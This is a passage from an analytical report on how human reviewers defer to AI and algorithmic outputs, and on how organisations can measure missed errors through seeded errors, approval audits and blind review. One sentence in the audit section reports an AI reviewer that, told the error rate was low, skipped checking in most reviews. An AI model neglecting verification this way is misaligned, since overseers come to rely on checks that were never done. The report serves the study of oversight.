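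The figure also describes denials, which physicians issued, not nH Predict's projections. A projection can be off by several days without leading to a wrong denial. A high success rate on appeal is also common throughout Medicare Advantage. Potter reports that insurers in the programme denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023, that about 12% of those denials were appealed, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded.

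The 0.2% figure may be more informative about coordinators' incentives. If it is roughly right, appeals reopened only about one denial in 500, so coordinators had little reason to fear that a wrong denial would be discovered.

### Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline

When someone calls the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener gathers the family's records and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later be placed outside the home. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides.

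Cases that score 18 or more are investigated by default, and a supervisor who wants to close one must go through an override process. In the earlier calculation, this raises K, the cost of intervening, only for disagreements with a high score. The rule doesn't make it harder to investigate a family with a low score, so the likely result is more unnecessary investigations. The county may reasonably want this, because overlooking abuse can be much worse than investigating a family without cause.

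For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. They found that how much staff relied on the tool's score depended partly on what information they had about a family that the tool lacked, and on how capable they thought the tool was. They list organisational pressures and incentives separately from these factors. A screener who thinks poorly of the tool can still feel pressure to go along with it.

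The tool had been in use for about five years, and many staff still found it a source of tension. They also did not always defer to it. An earlier analysis of the hotline's decisions found that staff, taken together, were able to compensate for mistaken scores.

This evidence differs from STAT's because the researchers watched people at work, with the county's permission, and spoke to current employees. Current employees are less likely than dismissed ones to have a grievance, though they may be more careful about what they tell a visitor. The study describes the pressure that thirteen people in one office perceived, so it can't establish how many screening decisions that pressure changed. Kawakami and colleagues praise the county's openness and willingness to improve, which contrast sharply with UnitedHealth's response.

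### Approval by the batch at Cigna, and compulsory AI at Coinbase

An organisation can also make agreement so quick that it hardly needs a target. Cigna, another large insurer, is fighting a lawsuit over a system called PxDx. According to the complaint, as Potter describes it, PxDx let the company's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. At that speed a doctor has no time to open a file, let alone disagree with the system. Potter mentions no quota, and no penalty for slower doctors. This is the weakest evidence here, because it is an unproven claim relayed by a critic of the industry. But it suggests checking whether software in other organisations lets people approve many items together but makes them reject items individually. If it does, objecting already takes much more work than agreeing, even before a manager sets a target.

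*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a news report that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI coding tools. The company required engineers to use the tools, not to accept their output. An engineer could use the tool every day and still throw away most of what it wrote.

If an employer wants proof that staff use an AI tool, measuring use can become measuring agreement. In their study of a different company, He and colleagues used tool logs that recorded how many lines of code the AI suggested and what share the developer accepted. They counted a developer as a user of Cursor, one of the tools, in any month when the developer accepted at least one line. This is harmless in research, but a manager who ranked engineers by accepted lines would be rewarding them for agreeing with the AI, perhaps without realising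 it. Nothing in the report suggests that Coinbase did this.

### A software company that doubled its output

The company that He and colleagues studied is the best evidence that an ambitious target need not lead to visible damage. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by pull requests merged per engineer each month. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The study describes no penalty for missing the target.

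Its data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, while the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly.

Developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median code change grew from 35 lines to 61. Output barely moved when the target was announced, then rose as each developer started using the tools and gained experience with them. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. The researchers take this as evidence against gaming, but add that it does not establish the value of the extra code.

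Probably the most important difference between the two cases is that a developer at this company could meet the target by producing more, with a tool that helped, while a naviHealth coordinator could meet hers only if patients left close to the projected date. The company also did not score its reviewers on how many AI-written changes they approved, and they don't appear to have approved such changes without scrutiny. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month and found that those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments, took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging, and were no less likely to receive a human review.

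Even so, review became much thinner overall.

| Share of changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the shift, because the total number of changes grew 3.1-fold. If the shares apply to the same period, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, until it roughly equalled the total number of changes at the start. The number with a written comment also rose, by about two thirds, but mostly because more people were reviewing. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month throughout, while approving roughly twice as many without comment. It looks as though each reviewer had a fixed amount of attention to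 give and approved the additional changes with just a click.

### What reverts can and cannot reveal

A revert undoes an earlier change. Someone makes one after noticing a problem, tracing it to a particular change and deciding that removing the change is better than repairing it. The revert rate is therefore a good measure of sudden, obvious failures, such as an update that stops customers from logging in. If thinner review had let through many more of these failures, the rate should have risen. He and colleagues reasonably conclude that quality did not drop suddenly.

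Reverts are a poor measure of problems that take a long time to notice. A security hole may go unnoticed for a year. Code that is hard to understand may never break, but it slows down everyone who works on it later. Developers also fix many faults with a further change instead of a revert, presumably more often when the faulty change is large and other work already depends on it.

Growth also lowers the revert rate, because most of this month's reverts are of changes from earlier months, when the company made fewer changes. Its output grew by roughly 9% a month on average, so the measured rate for faults that take a month to find is about 8% lower than it would be at a company of constant size. For faults that take six months to find, it is about 40% lower.

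More seriously, a revert, like the penalty for a miss, depends on someone noticing the problem. The revert rate could stay flat because the AI's code was as good as the code it replaced, or because the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch. It could also stay flat if faults became more common while the people who might have recognised them read less of the code.

Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, while all changes per developer rose to 1.8 times. A customer who suffers from broken updates would care about the increase in reverts, even though reverts fell as a share of all changes.

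Missed errors could also show up later as bug fixes. Bug fixes per developer rose to about 2.6 times their earlier level, growing faster than other work. He and colleagues had no records linking each fix to its cause, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones that the AI had introduced. They did find that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, the developer responsible for it was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to propose a new feature there.

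## Experiments on accountability, workload and pay

naviHealth's coordinators had a length-of-stay target, heavy caseloads and managers who turned down their requests, all at the same time. Their accounts can't show how much each of these mattered. Experimenters can change one factor and leave the others alone, although the people they recruit usually have much less to lose than a coordinator.

### Typing in the correct figure

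For the emissions task described earlier, Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 people in the US through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. Each annotator checked ten figures. The researchers varied three things at random, which made eight versions of the task:

- Half of the annotators had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong, while the other half only had to mark it.
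- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the annotators saw an offer of a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10%, on top of the basic pay of £1.95.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. Four of them came with a wrong figure and three with a right one, so an annotator who rejected everything would have scored 57%. Actual accuracy was not much higher, at 66% to 68%.

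Annotators who had to type in a correct figure intervened less, missing more wrong figures but flagging fewer right ones. In the earlier calculation, this requirement raises K, the burden of objecting, but only slightly, since the right number was often elsewhere in the same table.

Raw accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68%) than without it (66%). This difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent, but the falls in interventions and false flags remained.

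Accuracy didn't drop when people were avoiding work, and a table from BlackBerry may be part of the reason. The AI's figure in it was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of annotators judged it correctly. Someone who suspected an error there but clicked "correct" to avoid typing in a replacement would have been right by accident.

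How often annotators caught an error depended heavily on its type.

| What was wrong with the AI's figure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt, for example with two digits confused | 82% |
| Taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | about 77% |
| Against the rules for which emissions count | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, so annotators did not have to remember them, but understanding them was much harder than comparing two numbers.

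Annotators whose first three figures were all wrong were about as likely to accept the next wrong figure as those who had seen no errors. They may have judged each table on its own, or already had an opinion of AI that three examples couldn't change. Ten tables may also be too few for trust or fatigue to build up.

The bonus had no clear effect on accuracy, misses or false flags either.

The experiment had no group that read the tables without an AI figure, so it can't show how many of the misses were due to the AI's suggestion and how many would have happened anyway. Anyone measuring how pre-labels shift a dataset would need that comparison.

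### Attitudes to AI

A week before the task, 1,230 of the annotators had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate overall. The sceptics intervened more, so they also raised more false flags. Beck and colleagues found that attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The annotators who had not taken the survey performed much like the more favourable half of those who had, so an organisation that recruits without asking about attitudes to AI may get a fairly trusting group.

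These attitudes were not randomly assigned. Sceptics may also be more careful or better with tables, and if so, persuading an enthusiast to be sceptical might not make her more accurate.

The sceptics' advantage in accuracy also depends on how many of the AI's answers are wrong. In this experiment four in seven were wrong, far more than most organisations would tolerate. To take an example with invented rates, suppose a sceptic misses 30% of errors and falsely flags 40% of right answers, while an enthusiast misses 40% of errors and falsely flags 35% of right answers.

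| | Sceptic | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when four in seven answers are wrong | 65.7% | 62.1% |
| Accuracy when 5% of answers are wrong | 60.5% | 64.8% |

The sceptic catches more errors in both cases, but she is the less accurate reviewer when the AI is better. An organisation that wants to recruit sceptics should first decide how many false flags it will accept for each extra error caught.

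*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) finds a similar link between trust and misses. The researchers gave 359 people seven short reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Two thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which had been secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the obvious one on others. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

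Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to. But Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the puzzles, so the trust participants reported may partly reflect how the session had gone. Beck and colleagues avoided that problem by asking a week in advance.

### Accountability in flight simulators

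Much of the early research on accountability comes from aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a desktop flight task that her research group used. Students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of the 80 students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

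The students knew that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges never did. Even so, those with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and each time they did so counts as a miss in the sense used here. They also overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.18 among students without it. Overall, the aid still raised the number of correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100.

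These students underestimated the machine's reliability, guessing about 82% when it was 94%. Their misses seem to have come from not looking at the gauges, or not acting on what they saw, while they were busy with the joystick.

In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants made fewer of these errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This is encouraging for managers who want to hold reviewers responsible for what they approve, but it doesn't support hourly quotas, which hold reviewers accountable for speed.

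The result was different with professional pilots. In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and making them accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, but the researchers found this by looking back through the data, and such pilots may simply be more conscientious.

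One possible reason for the difference is that professional pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes, so an experimenter's instructions add little. If so, extra accountability would help most where reviewers expect no consequences for missing an error, as in a queue where nobody checks approvals.

### Time pressure

Pathologists often have to estimate by eye what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because counting them would take too long. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to do this for 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI was a working model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

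To measure reliance on the AI, the researchers compared how far each expert's final estimate was from her own earlier one and from the AI's:

reliance = |final − own| ÷ (|final − own| + |final − AI's|)

An expert who estimated 20% alone, then saw the AI's estimate of 40% and settled on 30%, would score 0.5. An expert who ignored the AI would score 0, and one who copied it would score 1.

Reliance was significantly higher with a time limit than without one. If the expert's score in this example rose from 0.5 to 0.55, her final estimate would move from 30% to 31%. Even a shift that small can matter near a cut-off. One form of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, and a sample with fewer may give a false negative.

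The measure ignores the direction of the change. If the same expert had said 10% the second time, moving away from the AI, she would still score 0.25. People's estimates also vary from one day to another, so some of the apparent reliance is probably noise. In a separate statistical model that accounts for direction, the AI's estimate influenced experts almost as much as their own earlier estimate did, and its influence was greater under time pressure.

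Rosbach and colleagues also counted cases in which an expert had been on the right side of the 25% cut-off alone, then ended up on the wrong side together with the AI. This happened in about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, or roughly 40 of 560. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, though it did make the resulting errors larger. (The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often a wrong AI answer misled someone who would have been right alone.)

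The AI improved accuracy overall and offset some of the harm that time pressure did to experts working alone. A hospital with too few pathologists could reasonably take this study as a reason to use the AI.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied on automation more when they were short of time and another in which they relied on it less. Shaw and Nave ran a second experiment with 485 people, half of whom had 30 seconds for each puzzle. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, the time limit generally reduced accuracy, and people still relied heavily on the chatbot.

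These time-limited experiments also leave out one pressure of an hourly quota, which is that objecting takes extra time. The pathologists had to enter a number whether or not they agreed with the AI, so disagreeing took no extra work.

### Rewards for being right

The clearest evidence that money can reduce deference comes from a series of experiments about films. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six questions about small visual details, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so that following it would not be a sensible way to save effort. Participants could always decline to answer.

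In the last experiment, which had 853 participants, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much as a pre-label does. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing if they declined to answer. They saw a reminder of the incentive on every question.

| | Right | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no reward | 27% | 35% | 38% |
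| No AI, reward | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| AI, no reward | 7% | 1% | 92% |
| AI, reward | 14% | 7% | 79% |

The reward doubled the share of correct answers among people who saw the AI's answers but had no effect among those who didn't. This suggests that it made people more willing to overrule the AI rather than better at remembering films. In two earlier experiments, participants could choose whether to consult the AI, and those with money at stake did so less often (in one experiment, an average of 4.53 times out of six, compared with 5.27).

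Even so, most of the AI's effect remained. Under this payment rule, participants should answer only if they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. Those who saw the AI's answers and stood to lose money still answered 93% of the questions. They would have lost an average of 6.5 cents per question, compared with 0.7 cents for those without the AI. Participants with the AI would have done better financially by declining to answer, but they seem not to have realised it. In an earlier experiment in the series, with no money at stake, access to the AI had raised people's average confidence in their answers from 30 to 76 out of 100.

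A reward for accuracy lowers the threshold at which a reviewer should object and gives her a reason to look harder. But if she has looked and still believes the AI is right, she will accept its answer however much she is paid.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, produced a larger change. PsyPost reports that a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback together raised how often people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. The same people received both, so it's unclear how much the money contributed. The feedback told participants whether each answer was right, so anyone who had followed the chatbot to a wrong answer learned that it made mistakes. Reviewers rarely get this feedback, because there would be little need for a review if someone already knew the right answer.

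Two other studies found no clear benefit from higher stakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy did not significantly improve AI-assisted raters' overall accuracy or reduce their over-reliance on the AI, though it did appear to help on harder examples. This differs from an earlier finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues that larger rewards reduce over-reliance. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide and, if anything, deferred to the AI more often when it was wrong. The increase in deference was not statistically significant, but it would make sense if participants thought the AI was better at the task than they were, since those who most wanted to be right would then rely on it more.

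### Whether incentives or attitudes matter more

Beck and colleagues found that attitudes predicted who missed errors and that a bonus had no effect. A manager could conclude that incentives matter little, and that she should choose reviewers carefully and leave the targets unchanged.

The bonus was a weak test of that idea. An average annotator had a 10% chance of winning £0.75, which is worth 7.5 pence, or about 4% of basic pay. Annotators spent roughly nine minutes on the ten tables. An annotator who doubled her chance of winning by taking twice as long would have gained another 7.5 pence for nine more minutes of work, or 50 pence an hour. In the film experiments, by contrast, every answer counted towards the bonus, and six right answers would have earned 60 cents on top of basic pay of only 30 pence.

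Beck and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have been trying hard already and that the task was difficult. Some annotators wrote to say how much they cared about doing it well. Difficulty probably explains most of the misses on the counting rules, since a bonus doesn't give annotators accounting knowledge they lack. It is a less convincing explanation for the easier errors. Annotators let through 18% of the misspelt figures and about 23% of those from the wrong year or category, and a closer look should have caught many of these.

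The best reply comes from the same experiment. Having to type in a number is also an incentive, because it makes objecting slightly more work than agreeing, and annotators responded to it. A little extra work for every objection evidently changed their behaviour more than a small prize that nine out of ten of them would never receive. Performance targets are much more like the extra work than the prize, since every intervention counts against the reviewer as soon as she makes it.

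Nobody in these experiments lost anything just for disagreeing with the AI. The bonuses rewarded accuracy, so they tested whether money makes people more careful. At naviHealth, the concern was that staff who had already found a reason to object would keep quiet. A volunteer who checks ten tables and leaves has no manager to displease and no job to lose, so a null result on a 75-pence bonus provides very little evidence about the threat of dismissal. It is better evidence that a small bonus is unlikely to fix a review programme. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) is one attempt to design incentives that specifically target over-reliance.

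In the earlier calculation, a reviewer's attitude affects how likely she thinks an error is, while her target affects how likely an error must seem before she objects. Removing an intervention target may therefore change little in a team of enthusiasts, who rarely suspect errors, but removing a strict one could have a large effect in a team of sceptics.

Managers can also change a target much more easily than reviewers' opinions of the AI. Beck and colleagues' annotators did not become noticeably more suspicious after three errors in a row, and Skitka's students followed wrong instructions from an aid even though they underestimated its reliability. If lower trust does not reliably lead to more checking, selecting sceptics or warning staff that the AI makes mistakes may achieve less than the correlation with attitudes suggests.

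## Telling a deferential reviewer from an accurate model

A manager who wants fewer interventions can cite good evidence that people often make things worse when they overrule a model, so more suspicion does not always help.

### When people overrule a good model

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for the same low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and encouraged but did not require managers to use the ratings. Turnover was expensive because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. Once a location adopted the test, its new workers stayed about 25% longer.

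Managers could still overrule the test by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available, or a red one ahead of either. On average, they did so 22% as often as they could have. A manager who overruled the test one standard deviation more often than average hired people who stayed about 6% less time. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who did so most should have ended up with the best workers.

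Some applicants whom a manager passed over were hired in a later month, which allowed a direct comparison. Green and yellow applicants who had been passed over for a red one stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red one did. The firms that measured output per hour saw no gain in productivity to offset the red hires' shorter stays.

The researchers could not see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would look as if she had overruled the test. The result held when they kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where that mistake is less likely. Hoffman has since said, in Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution*, that the pattern varied across managers.

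*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of 62 bail judges in a large American city, is even less favourable to human judgement. An algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant before trial. The judges' legal task was to release most people while limiting misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall, across 37,855 cases.

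A judge who releases more people will see more misconduct however skilled she is. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% it rated safest. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done, so they estimated this from the results of more lenient judges, which was possible because the court assigned cases almost at random.

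The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, which the algorithm did not consider, and much less to demographic factors such as race.

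This is the best argument for a low intervention rate, and a manager with 62 such judges could reasonably want fewer overrides. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical model in which leaning towards the AI's advice improves decisions if the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen them if it is less accurate.

The argument is weaker for the many kinds of review that, unlike hiring and bail decisions, don't depend on forecasts. Nobody can look up how long an applicant will stay. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) contrasts such forecasts with tasks where people can in principle know the right answer, such as noticing that software has labelled a dog as a cat. Checking an emissions figure against a company's own table is the second kind of task, so a reviewer who disagrees with the model there has a much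 better chance of being right.

### Two teams with the same intervention rate

The skilled and unskilled bail judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court that ranked its judges by override rate therefore couldn't tell which ones were skilled. Hoffman and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. In their model, managers overrule a test more often if they are biased or if they are well informed.

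A low intervention rate is just as ambiguous. In the earlier example, the team made 41 interventions per 1,000 outputs after its manager set targets. Another team could have the same rate because it reviews a better model, even though it catches nearly all of that model's errors.

| | Team with targets | Careful team, better model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 30 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 25 | 27 |
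| Misses | 25 | 3 |
| False flags | 16 | 14 |
| Interventions | 41 | 41 |

The two teams differ much only in their misses, which an ordinary dashboard does not include. Even the share of interventions that prove correct is similar, at 61% and 66%. To tell them apart, someone has to find out what reviewers do when the model is wrong.

### Wrong scores on the Allegheny hotline

When Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline began using the screening tool in August 2016, a software fault caused some database queries to return zeros in place of real entries. The tool therefore calculated some of its risk scores from incomplete records. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far too low and a smaller number were too high.

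De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with the scores on the screen. Staff investigated calls with the same displayed score at different rates depending on whether the score was correct, so they were not following the tool blindly. The figures below are for calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15.

| Displayed score | Share investigated | Share of investigated families offered services |
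|---|---|---|
| Too low | almost 60% | more than half |
| Correct or too high | about 30% | 15% |

The last column suggests that staff were usually right to disagree. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that the caseworkers who investigate a family never see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly. But staff left about 40% of these underestimated calls uninvestigated, and some of those families probably needed help too.

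Among calls that should have scored high enough for investigation by default, staff investigated about the same share whatever score appeared, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

Staff were much worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls the tool marked for default investigation, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Among calls scored below that level, they investigated overestimated ones about as often as correctly scored ones. One likely reason is that people fear missing abuse more than making an unnecessary visit. Closing a marked case also required a supervisor's approval. The fault itself may also have contributed, because when missing entries made a score too low, staff could still find the alarming entries in the family's records.

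It helped that the staff could open the records behind each score and that many had screened calls for years before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would cope as well.

In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) compared 11 senior screeners, who had worked without the tool, with 16 junior screeners, who had only worked with it, and 49 temporary staff. The juniors followed the score slightly more closely than the seniors. Among otherwise similar calls, a score five points higher made a senior screener about 4 percentage points more likely to investigate and a junior screener about 5.5 points more likely.

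Yet the juniors compensated for the fault just as well. When the score was too low and the call was not marked for default investigation, seniors were 14 points more likely to investigate than if the score had been correct, and juniors 15 points. These estimates are precise enough that a large gap would probably have shown up. This is reassuring about new staff who work with experienced colleagues, but it is weaker evidence about an office where nobody remembers working without the tool.

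Neither study proves that the hotline's staff made good decisions overall. The "correct" score is only what the software would have calculated from complete records, and it can be wrong about a child. Cheng and Chouldechova say they studied patterns in decisions, not their quality. Rittenhouse and colleagues come closer to measuring quality by checking which children were later removed from their homes. They find that both unnecessary investigations and missed cases became less common after the tool arrived, so some of the staff's increased agreement with it was probably justified.

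The screeners did not know about the fault, which lasted until February 2019, but they corrected for it call by call. Anyone who looked only at how often they disagreed with the tool would have had trouble telling those corrections from stubbornness.

### Seeded errors

An organisation can estimate its reviewers' catch rate, the share of wrong outputs on which they intervene, without waiting for a fault. It can plant errors among the real outputs and count how many the reviewers catch.

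For years, airports have used software that projects stored images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags, because security officers rarely see a real bomb or gun. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many countries require it and that airports also use it to identify officers who miss too many threats. But some of the images look artificial, and an officer who learns to recognise the artefacts will score well without being any better at finding a real weapon.

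Realistic errors are hard to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in scientific papers, and the models found the first set so easily that the test was useless. The better errors deleted something, such as the sentence explaining how a paper's authors had calculated their main measure. Reviewers then had to notice that information was missing, which is harder than spotting a false statement.

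Planted errors also tend to be easy ones, because each needs a known right answer. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experienced teachers to rate teaching videos with the help of an AI judge. The researchers planted 34 errors by changing some of the judge's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They discarded eight, mainly because the experts had no clear consensus or nobody could verify the error from the video alone. Real errors of that kind remain in the review queue, and they are probably the ones reviewers miss most often.

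(The teachers did fairly well on the 26 that remained. Given one planted score and one sound one, they would have expressed less agreement with the planted one about 77% of the time. They also had an instruction that few reviewers get, to verify the AI's scores and not copy them.)

The mix of seeded errors matters as much as their realism. In the emissions experiment, annotators caught 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of those that broke the counting rules. If four fifths of the model's real errors broke the rules and the rest were misspellings, an organisation that seeded only misspellings would report a catch rate of 82% when the true rate was about 41%.

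Copying errors that the model has made before is a good way to get the mix of errors roughly right, but it leaves out any type of error that nobody has caught.

Even perfect seeds can change the reviewer behaviour they are supposed to measure. Adding 100 seeds to 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, would raise the error rate from 5% to almost 14%, and reviewers who notice may start looking harder. Spreading the same 100 over 10,000 outputs would raise it only to about 6%. Paying reviewers for catching seeds gives them even more reason to learn what the seeds look like.

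Seeding errors takes time, both to write them and for reviewers to check them. It also requires a reliable way to remove any seeded error that a reviewer accepts, before that error reaches a patient or customer.

The number of seeds determines how precise the estimate is. If reviewers catch 60% of them, the true catch rate for errors of that type is probably within these ranges:

| Seeded errors | Likely range |
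|---|---|
| 25 | 41% to 79% |
| 100 | 50% to 70% |
| 400 | 55% to 65% |

A hundred seeded errors are enough to show that a team's catch rate has fallen from 80% to 50%, but far too few to rank ten reviewers who each saw ten of them.

### Approval audits

An approval audit avoids the problem of artificial errors because it checks a random sample of outputs that reviewers actually accepted. The share of the sample that is wrong can be used to estimate how many errors reviewers missed in total. The catch rate is then the number of errors they caught divided by the sum of caught and missed errors.

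Misses are rare among accepted outputs, so the audit needs a large sample. Checking 200 of the 959 outputs the team accepted after the targets should find about five of its 25 misses. If each check takes ten minutes, that is about 33 hours of work by someone skilled enough to catch what the reviewer missed.

If an auditor finds only five misses in a sample of 200, the total among the 959 approvals could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to about 50. The audit would then be consistent with a catch rate anywhere from about a third to 71%, although the true rate is 50%. Since the team missed 10 errors before it had any targets, this one audit could not establish that misses had increased. Repeating the audit every month would help, as would checking a larger share of the approvals where a miss would do most harm, as long as the auditors correct for this when they estimate the total.

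Auditors can also defer. They usually see the model's answer and know that a colleague has already accepted it. They have less reason to expect an error than the reviewer had, because only 2.6% of accepted outputs are wrong, compared with 5% of all outputs. Using an AI auditor does not necessarily solve this. When Lijo correctly told his AI reviewer that the error rate was 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews.

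The teaching-video study suggests how much seeing the AI's output can affect an auditor's scores. Dong and colleagues compared the AI judge's scores with the consensus of the 12 teachers, who had rated the videos before seeing any AI output. They also compared them with final scores that a researcher set after reading the teachers' ratings, their discussion and the AI's comments. The AI's average error was 0.85 points against the teachers' consensus and 0.55 against the researcher's scores.

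The researcher may have been right more often than the teachers, since the AI's comments could have pointed out real problems. But an organisation that used only the researcher's judgments as its standard could not rule out that its AI scored well because it had influenced the person marking it. Dong and colleagues therefore use the teachers' consensus as the main comparison.

An auditor who misses errors makes the reviewers look better than they are. If she overlooks two of the five misses in her sample, the estimated total falls from about 24 to about 14, and the team's catch rate appears to be about 63% instead of 50%. The organisation can test for this by including a few known misses in her sample, or by asking her to record her own answer before she sees the model's.

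### Blind review of a random sample

Seeded errors and approval audits don't show what reviewers would have decided without the model. To find out, the organisation hides the model's answers for a random sample of outputs and has reviewers do those tasks from scratch. Other reviewers review the same items as usual. A careful adjudicator then determines the right answer for each item.

Suppose the organisation did this for all 1,000 outputs in the example after the targets, with these invented results for the blind reviewers:

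| | Right without the model's answer | Right with the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| When the model is wrong (50) | 35 | 25 |
| When the model is right (950) | 760 | 934 |
| Total | 79.5% | 95.9% |

The team lost ten correct decisions and gained 174 by seeing the model's answer. The best available estimate of the harm from deference is those ten decisions, and the much larger gain is the reason to keep the model.

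The emissions experiment lacked this comparison, which takes more reviewer time than any of the other measurements because it gives up all the time the model was meant to save. A random sample of 200 would take a fifth as much time as the full exercise and would be enough to learn how much the model helps. But it would contain only about ten wrong outputs, far too few to learn how often reviewers accept the model's errors. Adding seeded errors to the sample makes up some of the shortage.

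One blind reviewer's disagreement with the model is weak evidence that the model is wrong, because skilled people also disagree with each other. In the teaching-video study, the typical teacher's blind ratings were 0.87 points away from the consensus, about the same as the AI's. This is why the adjudicator is necessary, and why she should not see which answer came from the model.

The comparison also does not show why reviewers defer. Automation bias, the manager's targets or both could have caused the ten lost decisions. Separating these causes would require a group of reviewers who see the model's answers but have no targets.

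### Separating skill from willingness to object

An organisation that has estimated how many errors its reviewers miss can work out whether they have become worse at recognising errors or less willing to object to them. Psychologists separate the two using signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to people who oversee AI.

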